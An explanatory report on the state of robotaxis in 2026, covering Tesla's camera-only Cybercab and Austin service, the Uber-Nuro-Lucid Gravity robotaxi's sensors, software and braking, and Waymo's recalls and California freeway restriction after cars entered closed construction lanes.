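Tesla unveiled the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals, in October 2024. By July 2026, Tesla was testing the car on public roads in Austin (Curry, *Elon Musk’s Driverless Cybercab Finally Hits Public Roads*, 2026). Passenger rides began on 3 September. The next day, NHTSA opened an audit of whether the car meets federal safety rules (ABC7 San Francisco, *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis*, 2026).

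Tesla's current Bay Area service uses human drivers, so it cannot include the Cybercab, which has no controls for a driver. To carry paying passengers in the Cybercab, Tesla would need driverless deployment permits from both the DMV and the CPUC. A photograph in Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) shows a Cybercab on Interstate 280 near Palo Alto on 19 September 2026. Tesla has fitted temporary steering wheels to some test Cybercabs, so the car may not have been driverless.

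### The argument over cameras

Musk's main argument is that people drive by sight. Road builders designed signs, lane markings and signals for human eyes, and a car with cameras on every side can see more than a driver can. A neural network can estimate distance from how objects move between video frames and from the overlap between camera views. Musk also argues that extra sensors can make a car less safe. If the radar detects an obstacle and the cameras do not, the software has to choose which sensor to rely on, and it may brake unnecessarily or fail to respond to a real obstacle.

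The argument for Tesla's approach is also commercial. Cameras cost far less than lidar, and Tesla already builds them into every car it sells. Tesla also relies less than Waymo on detailed maps made in advance, which should let it enter new cities faster.

Critics reply that a camera system has to infer distances that lidar measures directly. Errors in those estimates matter most when the object is unusual or the light is poor. Low sun, fog or dust can also affect several cameras at once, and the car has no other type of sensor to fall back on. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in such conditions involving Full Self-Driving, one of which killed a pedestrian. Those cars had drivers who were supposed to be watching the road.

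Waymo objects to the development strategy as well as the sensors. In August 2026 it described the plan of improving a driver-assistance system until it needs no driver as a "false summit", a lower peak that climbers mistake for the top. Waymo didn't name Tesla, but *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) took Tesla to be the target. A supervised system can look nearly finished because its driver corrects its rare failures. Without a driver, the software has to handle those cases itself, and removing the remaining failures may take far more work than all the development before it.

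Tesla's driverless rides in Texas have shown that cameras and a neural network can carry passengers through a large city with nobody at the wheel. It is still unclear whether they can do so as safely as Waymo's sensors, especially in bad weather or glare. Tesla's cost argument has weakened a little, because Waymo's newest system uses fewer sensors and costs less than its predecessor.

### Driverless rides in Austin

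Tesla opened its Austin service to invited riders on 22 June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. A San José State University engineering professor told Fuentes and colleagues that early videos showed cars braking for no visible reason, taking wrong turns and letting passengers out at intersections.

Tesla began giving some rides in Austin with no employee in the car on 22 January 2026. By June it had extended the unsupervised service to a larger part of the city, with dozens of cars, according to iTech Post's *Tesla Launches Larger Unsupervised Robotaxi Service in Austin as Autonomous Vehicles Grow* (2026).

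The mileage then rose quickly. On 22 July Tesla reported more than 380,000 unsupervised miles (Compton, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, 2026). The total was 1 million six weeks later (Dow, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*, 2026) and 10 million by December (财闻, *特斯拉股东大会*, 2026). Tesla must therefore have averaged about 700,000 miles a week over the three months to December.

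In the week ending 18 October, Tesla's cars drove 438,000 miles in Austin without a monitor. A chart comparing this with Waymo's 406,000 miles a week in the city spread online, and Musk replied that it "was never a real contest." As Lambert (2026) pointed out in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, the chart compared Tesla's best week with Waymo's weekly average for April to June. The Waymo figure was older because the company publishes its mileage about three months after each quarter ends.

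Tesla drove 558,000 miles nationally in its best week by then, while Waymo had averaged 3.9 million a week in the spring. Waymo drove more in the Bay Area alone than Tesla did everywhere. If each Tesla covered about 1,000 miles a week, roughly what Waymo's mileage and fleet size suggest for its own cars, Tesla would have needed about 560 driverless cars that week. This estimate is rough because Tesla may use its cars more or less heavily than Waymo.

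### Nevada's limit of 10 cars, then 5,000

On 5 June 2026, Tesla asked the Nevada Transportation Authority for permission to run up to 5,000 vehicles in and around Las Vegas. An interim order of 27 July allowed 10. The order confined them to the Las Vegas Strip, barred passenger trips on roads with speed limits above 45 miles per hour, banned pickups at the main airport and required "appropriate human supervision", according to *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10* (Popa, 2026).

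On 20 August the commissioners voted unanimously to raise the limit to 5,000 for the first 12 months of Tesla's permit. They allowed Waymo and a third company, Aviari Services, 1,000 each. The Nevada Transportation Authority (2026) said the companies could not carry passengers until they met its conditions, which include proof of insurance, vehicle inspections and a review of their apps. Each company must start service within 120 days of receiving its permit.

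The 5,000 figure is the maximum Tesla requested and gives little indication of how many cars it has or can supply. On 3 December none of the eight cities in Tesla's Robotaxi service was in Nevada, and Musk was still describing Las Vegas as a future market for the Cybercab.

### Crashes

Tesla has to report its robotaxi crashes to NHTSA under the same federal order as Waymo. By mid-January 2026 it had reported 14 crashes in Austin since the launch, over an estimated 800,000 miles, about one every 57,000 miles. Nearly all of that driving was with a monitor in the car. Several of the crashes happened at walking pace or slower, including two in which a Tesla backed into a fixed object. After one crash in July 2025, someone needed hospital treatment for a minor injury.

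This apparently poor rate is not comparable with the injury rates that Waymo publishes, because most of the 14 crashes injured nobody. It is also unfair to compare it with police records for human drivers, who seldom report a bump at 2 miles per hour. Waymo's crash descriptions are public, but NHTSA withheld Tesla's as confidential business information at Tesla's request, so outsiders could not tell who was at fault in Tesla's crashes.

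The driverless cars have a better record by Tesla's own count. The unsupervised service had no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists between 22 January and 18 October 2026, according to 财闻. Tesla's mileage announcements suggest that the cars covered 2 to 5 million miles in that time. Over that distance, a fleet would have had 1 to 3 injury crashes at Waymo's overall rate and 7 to 16 at the human benchmark rate for Austin.

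If Tesla's count is complete and uses Waymo's definition of an injury, its driverless cars have probably done better than human drivers. But they have driven far too few miles to show whether they are safer than Waymo's. Tesla also chooses where and when to run them, and easier areas or better weather would reduce crashes even with the same software.

The count covers only the passenger service. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla Cybercab loses its entire door panel in a Philadelphia crash* that a Cybercab lost its driver-side door panel in an October crash in Philadelphia, where Tesla has no permit to run robotaxis. It was unclear who caused the crash.

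The Bay Area service is even harder to judge, because many minor crashes in Tesla's cars there would never reach NHTSA's public data. Companies must report any crash involving a self-driving system if it causes more than $1,000 of property damage. They need to report a crash involving a Level 2 system, like the one in Tesla's Bay Area cars, only if somebody dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist.

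Tesla also says that cars using Full Self-Driving have major crashes at one-ninth of the average American rate. That figure covers software supervised by an attentive human, mostly in customers' own cars. It offers some support for the way Tesla operates in the Bay Area, but it doesn't measure how the cars would perform with the driver's seat empty.

### Musk's forecasts and the December 2026 meeting

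Musk has given dates for many of these steps in advance, usually too early:

| Date of forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | He would be "shocked" if California did not approve a driverless service in 2025 | Tesla applied for no new California permits in 2025 |
| October 2024 | Cybercab production before 2027, at a price below $30,000 | Tesla invited orders in November 2026 at $29,990 |
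| July 2025 | Autonomous rides for half the US population by the end of 2025, if regulators agreed | Austin only, with monitors on board |
| October 2025 | Service in eight to ten metropolitan areas by the end of 2025 | Eight cities in December 2026 |
| January 2026 | Approval of Full Self-Driving in Europe and China in February | In December, Musk was hoping for EU-wide and Chinese approval that month |

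Tesla eventually did some of what Musk forecast. It removed the monitors in Austin, reached eight cities about a year late and priced the Cybercab as promised, although buyers must also pay $299 a month for the self-driving software. In California, however, Tesla had not taken the first step towards meeting his forecast. By the summer of 2026, Musk was speaking more cautiously about robotaxis, according to *Tesla's driverless ambitions get regulatory reality check* (Huang, 2026).

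At the shareholder meeting on 3 December, Tesla said the Cybercab was carrying passengers in the Austin and Dallas areas and would start in the Miami area that month. Musk expected to sell "a few" Cybercabs in December and many more in 2027. For now, Tesla's staff move stuck Cybercabs remotely, and Tesla has not finished the software that would let owners do so. In October, Dow (2026) had argued in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that the first buyers would not be able to use the car at all.

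Tesla also said it hoped all its models would eventually join the Robotaxi fleet. At the same meeting, Musk disclosed a hardware fault in HW3, an older Tesla computer that is still in about 4 million cars. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis*, the fault cuts the chip's memory bandwidth, the speed at which it can move data, to one-eighth of the current AI4 computer's, when it should have been about a third. HW3 owners may therefore wait much longer for unsupervised driving, if their cars can run it at all.

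## What Uber, Nuro and Lucid each contribute to their robotaxi

Waymo develops its own driving system and buys the cars, while Tesla makes both. Uber, Nuro and Lucid divide the work among themselves. They announced their partnership on 17 July 2025, when a first prototype was already driving itself on a closed circuit at Nuro's Las Vegas proving grounds, according to Lucid (2025). Uber planned to invest in both partners and to put thousands of Lucid Gravity SUVs with Nuro's driving system on its app over six years.

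Each company lacked something the others had. Uber had riders but no longer had self-driving technology. Nuro had driverless software but no passenger car. Lucid made a suitable car, but InsideEVs notes that its driver-assistance system, DreamDrive Pro, is only Level 2.

### Uber's first self-driving programme

Uber had tried to develop the technology itself. In December 2016 it put self-driving cars on San Francisco's streets without the DMV's permission, and the agency made it take them off about a week later (Maxwell, 2026, *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area*). Uber also tested self-driving Volvos in Tempe, Arizona, where one flipped over in a collision in March 2017. A year later, the safety operator of another was watching a television show on her phone when the car struck and killed a woman walking her bicycle across the road.

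Meanwhile, Waymo was suing Uber over trade secrets. The case centred on Anthony Levandowski, a former Waymo executive whom Uber had hired to run its programme and then fired. Levandowski was convicted in 2020, and President Trump pardoned him the following year.

Uber sold its self-driving unit, ATG, to the developer Aurora at the end of 2020. Fortune (2026) links the sale to the Tempe crash and years of heavy losses. Uber then made deals with nearly every large robotaxi company except Tesla. Those companies owned and ran the cars, and Uber supplied the passengers.

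That approach cost Uber little, but it left the company dependent on partners that could also compete with it. Waymo offers rides through Uber in Austin and Atlanta, but plans to end the arrangement and launch its own app in both cities in January 2028. By buying some cars itself, Uber reduces the risk of a shortage and gains influence over their design, according to S&P Global (2026). However, it has to pay for those cars upfront, whereas in its ordinary business it can grow by signing up drivers who bring their own.

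### Nuro's change from delivery robots to licensing

Two engineers from Google's self-driving project, Jiajun Zhu and Dave Ferguson, founded Nuro. They first built small driverless delivery vehicles with no room for people. Nuro raised about $2 billion between 2019 and 2021 and planned to deploy thousands of these vehicles, according to Understanding AI's *How transformer-based networks are improving self-driving software*. It laid off almost half its staff between November 2022 and May 2023, and delayed its next vehicle to save money for research.

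Nuro announced in September 2024 that it would license its ADS, the Nuro Driver, to carmakers and ride-hailing companies (Nuro, 2024). Tilo Schwarz, Nuro's head of autonomy, explained the reasoning in an interview with Dickmann (2026). Nuro had found with its robots that software could learn to drive a small vehicle through a busy city and then apply much of that skill to another vehicle. Designing the software and vehicle too closely together makes this transfer harder, so Nuro keeps its general driving software separate from a thin layer that it adapts to each car.

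Nuro brought experience from running vehicles with nobody on board since 2020. Nuro's *We exist to make autonomy accessible to all* reports more than 2 million autonomous miles with no at-fault incidents, far fewer miles than the 271 million driverless miles in Waymo's safety statistics. Nuro judged fault itself, and the total includes several kinds of vehicle, so the record is weak evidence of how safely the Gravity will carry passengers.

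### Who builds, owns and runs the cars

Lucid builds the Gravity in Casa Grande, Arizona. Nuro added the sensors and other equipment to the first test car after Lucid built it, at Nuro's headquarters in Mountain View, according to Supercar Blondie's *Lucid's first ever Nuro-Uber robotaxi has rolled off the production line*. For the commercial fleet, Lucid is to install the hardware on its assembly line, and the cars will receive Nuro's software when Uber puts them into service.

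| Task | Company responsible |
|---|---|
| Building the car and installing the self-driving hardware | Lucid |
| Designing the sensor system and driving software | Nuro |
| Supplying the main computer and its lowest layers of software | Nvidia |
| Leading the safety case | Nuro |
| Designing the cabin experience and running the app | Uber |
| Owning the commercial fleet | Uber or its fleet partners |
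| Operating and maintaining the commercial fleet | Uber and its fleet partners |
| Providing remote assistance in the paid service | Not stated in the partners' announcements |
| Paying for a crash in the paid service | Not stated in the partners' announcements |

Lucid's 2025 announcement names Uber "or its third-party fleet partners" as the owner, so another company could own some of the cars. That company could also run the depots, where staff charge, clean and repair them. In April 2026, Electrek's *Uber begins early test rides of Lucid Gravity robotaxis* reported that Uber and an unnamed third-party partner would operate and maintain the fleet. The Next Web's *Uber and Nuro begin employee testing of a Lucid Gravity robotaxi* (2026) said only that a third-party operator was likely, and did not name one either.

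Nuro is the most likely provider of remote assistance, because it already has the software for monitoring and helping cars from a distance. Nuro also says on a general safety page that staff can "take control of vehicles if necessary", which would count as remote driving in California if it means steering and braking. But the page covers all of Nuro's vehicles, so it doesn't establish that anyone will drive a Gravity remotely.

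Responsibility for a crash is clearer in testing than in the future paid service. In its *Request for Exemption From the Commercial Registration Requirement for Drivered Pilot Program* (2026), Nuro told the CPUC that it would maintain and insure the Gravities during free public rides with an operator on board, and that it would train the operators. Those commitments apply only to the pilot.

Once Uber or a fleet partner owns the cars, an injured person might have a claim against several companies, depending on the cause. If the software sent the braking command too late, Nuro would probably be at fault. If it sent the command in time but the brakes responded too weakly, investigators would look at Lucid's design and at whoever maintained the car. The partners' contracts could then determine how they shared the cost.

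### The Gravity and its sensors

The Gravity is a large electric SUV, and the robotaxi version seats up to six passengers. Lucid gives the ordinary car's official range as up to 450 miles, which should mean fewer charging stops, though the robotaxi's roof equipment and computer may reduce that range. The Gravity's main weakness as a robotaxi is its price. Lucid's finance chief, Taoufiq Boussaid, acknowledged to InsideEVs that its cost made it a less than obvious choice, and that Lucid's planned midsize car, at roughly $50,000, may have more potential.

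The robotaxi uses cameras, lidar and radar, like Waymo's cars. Some of the sensors are in the bodywork and others are in the Halo, a low unit on the roof. Nuro published the design of its new sensor system in June 2025, a month before the partnership. Awan (2025), in *Nuro Driver’s next-gen sensor architecture revealed*, describes four kinds of camera:

- **Ultra-long-range cameras** have a narrow, 30-degree view and can detect very small objects far ahead, which matters most at freeway speeds.
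- **Long-range cameras** cover the road at ordinary distances.
- **Short-range cameras** cover the area close to the car.
- **Traffic-light cameras** look for signals. LED lights flicker faster than people can see, and a camera may catch one in the instant when it is dark, so Nuro chose cameras that compensate for this.

The lidar is solid-state, so it does not need the large spinning unit that many earlier self-driving cars had on the roof. It has fewer moving parts to wear out and is easier to install on an assembly line. Nuro uses long-range units to scan the road ahead and short-range units for the area around the car.

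Nuro's imaging radar produces a more detailed picture than ordinary car radar. Some units also measure height, which can help the software distinguish a stopped lorry from an overhead sign. A microphone picks up sirens, and an inertial unit measures the car's acceleration and rotation. According to NVIDIA's *Ready to Roll*, the system also includes equipment to clean the sensors.

Nuro once made its own lidar and radar because it couldn't buy units that were good enough. It now buys them from large automotive suppliers, which makes it easier to adapt the system to another manufacturer's car. Schwarz told Dickmann that Nuro first decides where and how fast a car must drive, then works out which sensors the car needs. Nuro simulates what each sensor can detect from its position on the vehicle and looks for the smallest set that gives enough coverage.

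Schwarz did not rule out using fewer types of sensor, but Nuro keeps cameras, lidar and radar unless it can prove that one of them adds nothing to safety where the car will drive. Tesla instead puts the burden of proof on adding a sensor.

### The computer and backup systems

Nvidia's Drive AGX Thor computer processes the sensor data and runs the driving software. Nvidia supplies the lowest layers of software, such as the drivers that let the computer communicate with its hardware, and Nuro writes everything above the operating system. Schwarz said Nuro tries not to tie itself too closely to one chip, so that it can offer the Nuro Driver to companies that prefer another.

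Putting so much on one central computer simplifies the car but makes that computer's failure more serious. Nuro's *AI-first autonomy* describes conventional checks on the AI and a "backup parallel autonomy stack", a second set of driving software. It does not specify whether the backup runs on separate hardware or whether it can do more than stop the car.

The rest of the car needs backups too, because nobody is there to press the brake pedal or turn the wheel if the powered assistance fails.

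NVIDIA's *A Force to Be Reckoned With* describes two power supply lines and a ring-shaped data network in Lucid's cars. If one supply fails, the other can keep essential systems running. Messages can travel either way around the ring, so one broken connection doesn't necessarily cut off the brakes or steering.

The steering has duplicate sensors for angle and turning force, and it continuously checks its own performance. The brakes have duplicate sensors for pressure and position. They also have a fail-operational path, meaning that the car can still brake properly after a component fails, according to Lucid's *Robotaxi Readiness* (2026). Lucid does not give the stopping distance after such a failure, which would show how well the backup works.

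### How the Nuro Driver perceives, predicts and plans

Most of Nuro's detailed technical posts date from 2022 to 2024, before it began work on the Gravity. Nuro published a newer "Universal Autonomy Model" in April 2026, so some details may have changed.

**Perception** means identifying what is around the car. Nuro's *Unified Perception Model* (2024) explains that the company originally used many small neural networks, each for its own task, such as detecting pedestrians or lane markings. These networks repeated much of the same analysis of the same images. Nuro replaced them with one model that takes in data from all the sensors and performs many tasks. The tasks share what the model has learned, which particularly helps those with few labelled examples.

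Nuro also combines the sensor data early, before the model identifies objects. This early fusion lets the model use a faint shape in a camera image together with a few lidar reflections, even if neither would be enough to identify an object on its own. In a simpler system, the cameras and lidar might each produce a list of objects, and another program would have to reconcile the lists.

The model can learn from examples how much to rely on each sensor in different conditions, which partly answers Musk's objection that the software must choose when sensors disagree. It can still learn the wrong balance, especially for conditions that are rare in its training data. Nuro trains the model on several generations of sensors to keep it from relying on the quirks of one camera or lidar unit.

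Nuro's *Autonomous driving for all roads and rides* describes a method for determining the layout of the road that starts with an inexpensive map and uses live sensor data to fill in or correct the details. If it works well, Nuro should need less preparation than Waymo before entering a new city, and its cars should handle changed roads better. However, the perception software has more to get right while the car is moving.

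**Prediction** starts from what Nuro calls the world state, a continually updated description of the car's movement and route, the road, and nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. Each of these road users has an identification number so the software can track them over time.

A pedestrian at the kerb might cross, wait or turn back, and the car has to allow for the dangerous possibility even if another is more likely. In a demonstration with a delivery robot, Nuro showed its software making several predictions and projecting each one 10 seconds ahead.

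**Planning** in the Nuro Driver combines learned behaviour with conventional safety checks. Schwarz gave the example of a police officer waving traffic through. Engineers could not write a rule for every gesture, so it makes sense to let a network learn from examples. But Nuro's software also produces a list of objects and their movements that engineers can read and use to test, for instance, whether it detects a pedestrian at a certain distance in rain, or to block a plan that would break a safety limit.

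Engineers can find the cause of a mistake more easily in the hybrid than in a pure end-to-end system. If the car fails to stop for a pedestrian, they can check whether it missed her, predicted that she would wait, or chose a bad path. But a list of objects can leave out useful information, such as whether the pedestrian is looking at her phone.

### How Nuro tests the software

Nuro divides driving into types of situation, such as merging or yielding, and collects evidence for each one from simulation, closed tracks and public roads. Ordinary lane changes are common enough that Nuro can test them with recorded driving, but it recreates near-crashes in simulation because they are rare and dangerous. It also deliberately causes faults, such as cutting off a sensor in simulation or disabling a real one on a test track, to see how the car responds.

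Schwarz said Nuro's list of situations should be complete by the time a car is on public roads, so the car should meet new examples of known situations but no new types. That standard is demanding, because a list for a single car could easily omit a problem that arises only across a fleet, such as the backlog of help requests from Waymo's cars during San Francisco's power failure.

### A stop for a pedestrian, from the sensors to the screen

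Suppose a Gravity is approaching a right turn at 25 miles per hour, or about 11 metres a second, when a woman steps towards the crossing. The cameras show a person, the lidar measures her distance and the radar measures her speed. The perception model combines the data, labels her a pedestrian and gives her a number.

The software then predicts that she might stop at the kerb or might be in the car's path when it turns. The planner has the car stop before the crossing, 31 metres away.

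To stop in that distance, the car must slow by about 2 metres per second every second, and the stop takes about five and a half seconds. The required deceleration is the square of the speed divided by twice the distance. Nuro's software only has to send this deceleration to the brakes. It does not have to calculate the pressure for each brake line.

Lucid's software determines how to produce that deceleration. It can run the electric motors as generators, which slows the car and returns energy to the battery, or apply the hydraulic brakes, which press pads against discs and turn the car's energy of motion into heat. It usually blends the two.

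If the loaded car weighs 3,000 kilograms, it needs a total braking force of about 6,000 newtons. Lucid has not published its exact method, but the division might look like this:

| Condition | Force from motors | Force from hydraulic brakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery has room for more energy | 4,500 N | 1,500 N | 6,000 N |
| Battery is nearly full | 1,500 N | 4,500 N | 6,000 N |
| Motors cannot help | 0 N | 6,000 N | 6,000 N |

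Nuro's request is the same in all three cases, and the passenger should feel the same smooth stop. As the car slows to walking pace, the motors become less useful for braking and the hydraulic brakes take over. The brake sensors also report how much braking force is available, so Nuro's software can allow more distance if the car cannot brake as hard as usual.

This arrangement makes it easier for Nuro to use its software in other cars. Schwarz said the connection can be limited to steering, braking and acceleration commands, plus status and safety signals. The arrangement also lets both companies investigate a problem by comparing the deceleration the software commanded with what the car delivered.

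Once the car has stopped, the passenger sees an explanation. An image from Lucid shows the planned right turn on a map with the words "Waiting for pedestrians". GeekRadar points out that this helps a passenger in the back, who may not be able to see the person in front of the car and has no driver to ask.

Nuro has also experimented with fuller explanations. *LAMBDA* (Arbabi, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model that runs on the car's own computer and answers questions about what the car is doing and why. The model receives the car's representation of the world around it and can refer to individual road users by number. During a demonstration ride in a Prius, its explanation to a reporter from Understanding AI was that the car had stopped for a pedestrian who might cross its path.

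A language model can give a convincing explanation that is wrong, and Arbabi and colleagues list such errors among the problems they still had to solve. The Gravity's short message could instead be a standard phrase that appears whenever the planner stops for a pedestrian, which would be less flexible but easier to check. Lucid does not say which method the car uses.

Passengers can also use the screens to change the temperature, seat heating and music, contact support, or ask the car to pull over, according to Nuro's joint programme page. Before the ride, an LED display on the Halo shows the passenger's initials so that people waiting at the same kerb can find the right car.

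## Waymo's freeway ban and its software recalls, April to November 2026

While Uber, Nuro and Lucid were preparing the Gravity, Waymo spent much of 2026 trying to keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes. Between April and November, it reported to NHTSA at least 24 cases in which a driverless car had entered a closed lane or construction zone.

### Phoenix in April, the Bay Area in May

The earliest case in Waymo's filings happened in Phoenix on 11 April, and five more followed there on 19 April. Each time, a car failed to recognise signs closing a ramp and drove past them into a construction zone, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo wrote and NHTSA published. Road crews had planned these closures in advance.

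Waymo's internal Field Safety Committee began reviewing the cases on 20 April and restricted freeway driving. The restriction applied to Phoenix, according to The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026). Waymo lifted it after making operational changes that it expected to improve awareness of closures and the response to them.

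On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove into freeway lanes where crews were working. They had been traveling in the lane next to the closed one and passed through the gaps between the cones. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* includes a Bay Area couple's account of speeding through a construction zone that month with police behind them. One passenger expected to die, and Waymo offered three free rides, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*.

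The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again, this time until engineers could find the causes. The changes after the Phoenix cases had probably done little to help a car in this position. Staff can mark a planned closure on a map before any car gets there, but a car already on the freeway has to interpret the cones itself.

### The June recall

A second internal group, the Safety Board, took up the problem on 1 June and asked for more information about how the cars behaved around construction. On 8 June it decided on a recall. Waymo reported the defect on 12 June, according to NHTSA's (2026) letter of acknowledgement, within the deadline of five working days. The recall covered all 3,871 cars with the fifth-generation Waymo Driver that could use freeways with nobody at the wheel.

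Waymo gave two causes, which could act together or separately. The software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone. It also sometimes prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of the zone.

The update addressed both causes by improving recognition of construction zones and giving them higher priority relative to other hazards. It also made cars slow down when the software detected that they might already be in a construction zone, and respond better to emergency vehicles in these zones. Waymo also changed how its staff identified planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered one.

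Waymo began installing the software on 16 June and finished on 29 June. Cars started returning to freeways on 25 June, 37 days after the committee had taken them off, and Bay Area customers could ride on freeways again from late July. The recall report contains no test results, so outsiders could judge the fix only by how the cars drove afterward.

### Why closed lanes are hard for the software

Freeways are simpler than city streets in many ways because they have no crossings, cyclists or oncoming traffic. Fox News describes freeways as predictable by design and construction zones as unpredictable. When a crew closes a lane, the car has to determine which signs, lines and barriers still apply.

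Cones are a weak signal of a closure because freeway crews may place them about 100 feet apart, leaving gaps that a car can easily fit through. The row works as a barrier only if the software joins the cones into a line and treats that line as a wall. At 65 miles per hour, a car passes a cone about once a second and would need about 210 metres to stop at the gentle braking rate in the Gravity example (2 metres per second every second).

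A simplified example shows how either of Waymo's two causes could lead to the same mistake. The numbers are invented, because Waymo has not published how its planner weighs these risks. Suppose a lorry ahead brakes suddenly. The car can brake hard behind it, at some risk of a collision, or move into the empty lane beyond the cones. The planner gives braking a penalty of 40. The penalty for moving over is the penalty for entering a closed lane multiplied by the estimated probability that the lane is closed.

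| Software | Probability that the lane is closed | Penalty for a closed lane | Cost of moving over | Cost of braking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working properly | 90% | 100 | 90 | 40 | Car brakes |
| Poor recognition | 30% | 100 | 30 | 40 | Car enters the closed lane |
| Wrong priority | 90% | 40 | 36 | 40 | Car enters the closed lane |

The closed lane scores well on most other measures, because there may be nothing in it to hit for hundreds of metres.

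Once the car has wrongly entered a construction zone, the cones separate it from other traffic. Cutting back through them at speed is risky, and stopping could leave the passengers in the path of a construction vehicle. If the software still has not recognised the zone, the car continues towards the crew at ordinary freeway speed. The instruction to slow down was therefore an important part of the June update, because it could reduce the danger even after the car had entered the zone.

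Maps can help with planned roadwork because road agencies publish closure schedules. But crews may start late, finish early or move along the road during the night, and closures after crashes are unscheduled.

### Eleven more entries, and a police traffic break

The chronology in Waymo's next recall report, 26E086, starts on 1 October. Eight more incidents had occurred by 6 November, and Wilkins reports that they involved both the fifth and sixth generations of the Waymo Driver. Some of the cars that received the June update had therefore probably entered closed lanes again.

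On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three cars drove into freeway lanes that a crew had coned off. This was almost certainly the incident the DMV described in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, when three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, a few miles south of San Francisco International Airport.

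News reports disagree about the date. Potter put the Burlingame entries on 5 November, but Rivers, reporting from the recall documents, gives 9 November for the group of three. KQED's article of 17 November supports the later date because it placed the incident in the previous week. The update came on 6 November, so it might have solved the problem if the cars had entered the day before. Entries on 9 November would mean that the update did not keep the cars out, assuming they had it.

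In the next incident, California Highway Patrol (CHP) officers were running a traffic break on northbound Interstate 280 near John Daly Boulevard, just south of San Francisco, while they cleared debris. In a traffic break, patrol cars slow every lane behind them until the road ahead is safe.

According to Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, a driverless Waymo approached the stopped traffic and edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars. It went briefly onto the shoulder, then dropped back into line after an officer swerved across to block it. A video of the encounter had more than 3.3 million views within about a week.

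Potter dated this incident to Friday 6 November. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026), written on 11 November, dated it to Tuesday 10 November. Rivers also placed it one day after the three entries, so 10 November is the better date.

### The DMV's restriction

On 11 November, the DMV restricted both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo's cars may not use California freeways with the driver's seat empty, even without passengers. Waymo can still test there with specialists behind the wheel, and its cars can still carry passengers on surface streets. The restriction is much milder than the suspension of Cruise in 2023.

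The public learned of the restriction on 17 November. Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesperson, told KQED that Waymo's driverless freeway operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. Groveman also cited the traffic break, and said that these incidents, on two days in November, came after the restrictions and corrective action that followed the seven entries in May.

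To get the restriction lifted, Waymo must show the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action. According to Potter, it must prove that the driverless system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards on freeways. The DMV has not given a timetable. In late November Waymo was still working on a permanent fix, and in the first days of December neither Waymo nor the DMV appears to have announced a return to freeways.

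Waymo went further than California required. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reported on 17 November that the company had stopped driverless freeway operations everywhere it had offered them. Besides the Bay Area and Los Angeles County, the pause covered Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's DMV has no authority.

Waymo referred to "recent freeway construction zone encounters" on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). It told other outlets that nobody had been hurt there, that the episodes were "largely isolated incidents", and that it was working with California officials to resume freeway driving.

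That description is hard to accept because 15 of the 24 entries reported in the filings happened on just three days: five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake when they meet the same closure, whereas seven human drivers would seldom misread the same row of cones on the same day. The clusters also suggest the simple safeguard of closing a stretch of freeway to the whole fleet as soon as the first car makes a mistake there.

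### Longer trips between Bay Area cities and to the airports

Short rides within San Francisco have changed little, because Waymo's app offered a freeway route only when it saved a meaningful amount of time. The ban has affected longer trips most. The trip of about 50 miles from San Francisco to San José would take about 55 minutes at an average of 55 miles per hour on the freeway, but two hours at 25 miles per hour on surface streets.

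Waymo can still serve San José's airport and the rental car centre at San Francisco International by city streets. At the same two speeds, the trip of about 13 miles from downtown San Francisco to its airport would take roughly 17 minutes longer without the freeway.

The restriction also limits the expansion that the CPUC approved in August. The Bay Bridge between San Francisco and Oakland is part of Interstate 80. If Waymo opened in Oakland while the restriction was in force, it could not drive passengers across the bridge without an operator, and would in practice have to run separate services in the two cities.

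Some of Waymo's customers may switch to Tesla's service or ordinary Uber cars for longer trips, because their human drivers can still use the freeways. A Waymo that spends two hours on a trip instead of one also has less time for other passengers.

The suspension earlier in the year gives little idea of how much losing freeway access reduces ridership. It began midway through one quarter and continued into the next, and Waymo's California rides fell by only 3% between those quarters. Summer travel, new cars and changes in demand could all have hidden a larger effect on freeway trips.

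### The two recalls of 19 November

Waymo filed two recalls on Thursday 19 November and announced them the next day. In one, 26E086, it described a system "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed freeway lanes. Waymo told reporters that a car might enter a closed lane in unusual circumstances and continue driving there. It knew of no collisions or injuries in the 11 cases. For now, Waymo's remedy is to keep its cars off freeways.

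The other recall concerned intersections where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision. A Waymo was following an officer's directions when something temporarily hid the officer from view. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, 13 days before it filed the recall. A company has to report a safety defect even if it has already repaired every affected vehicle.

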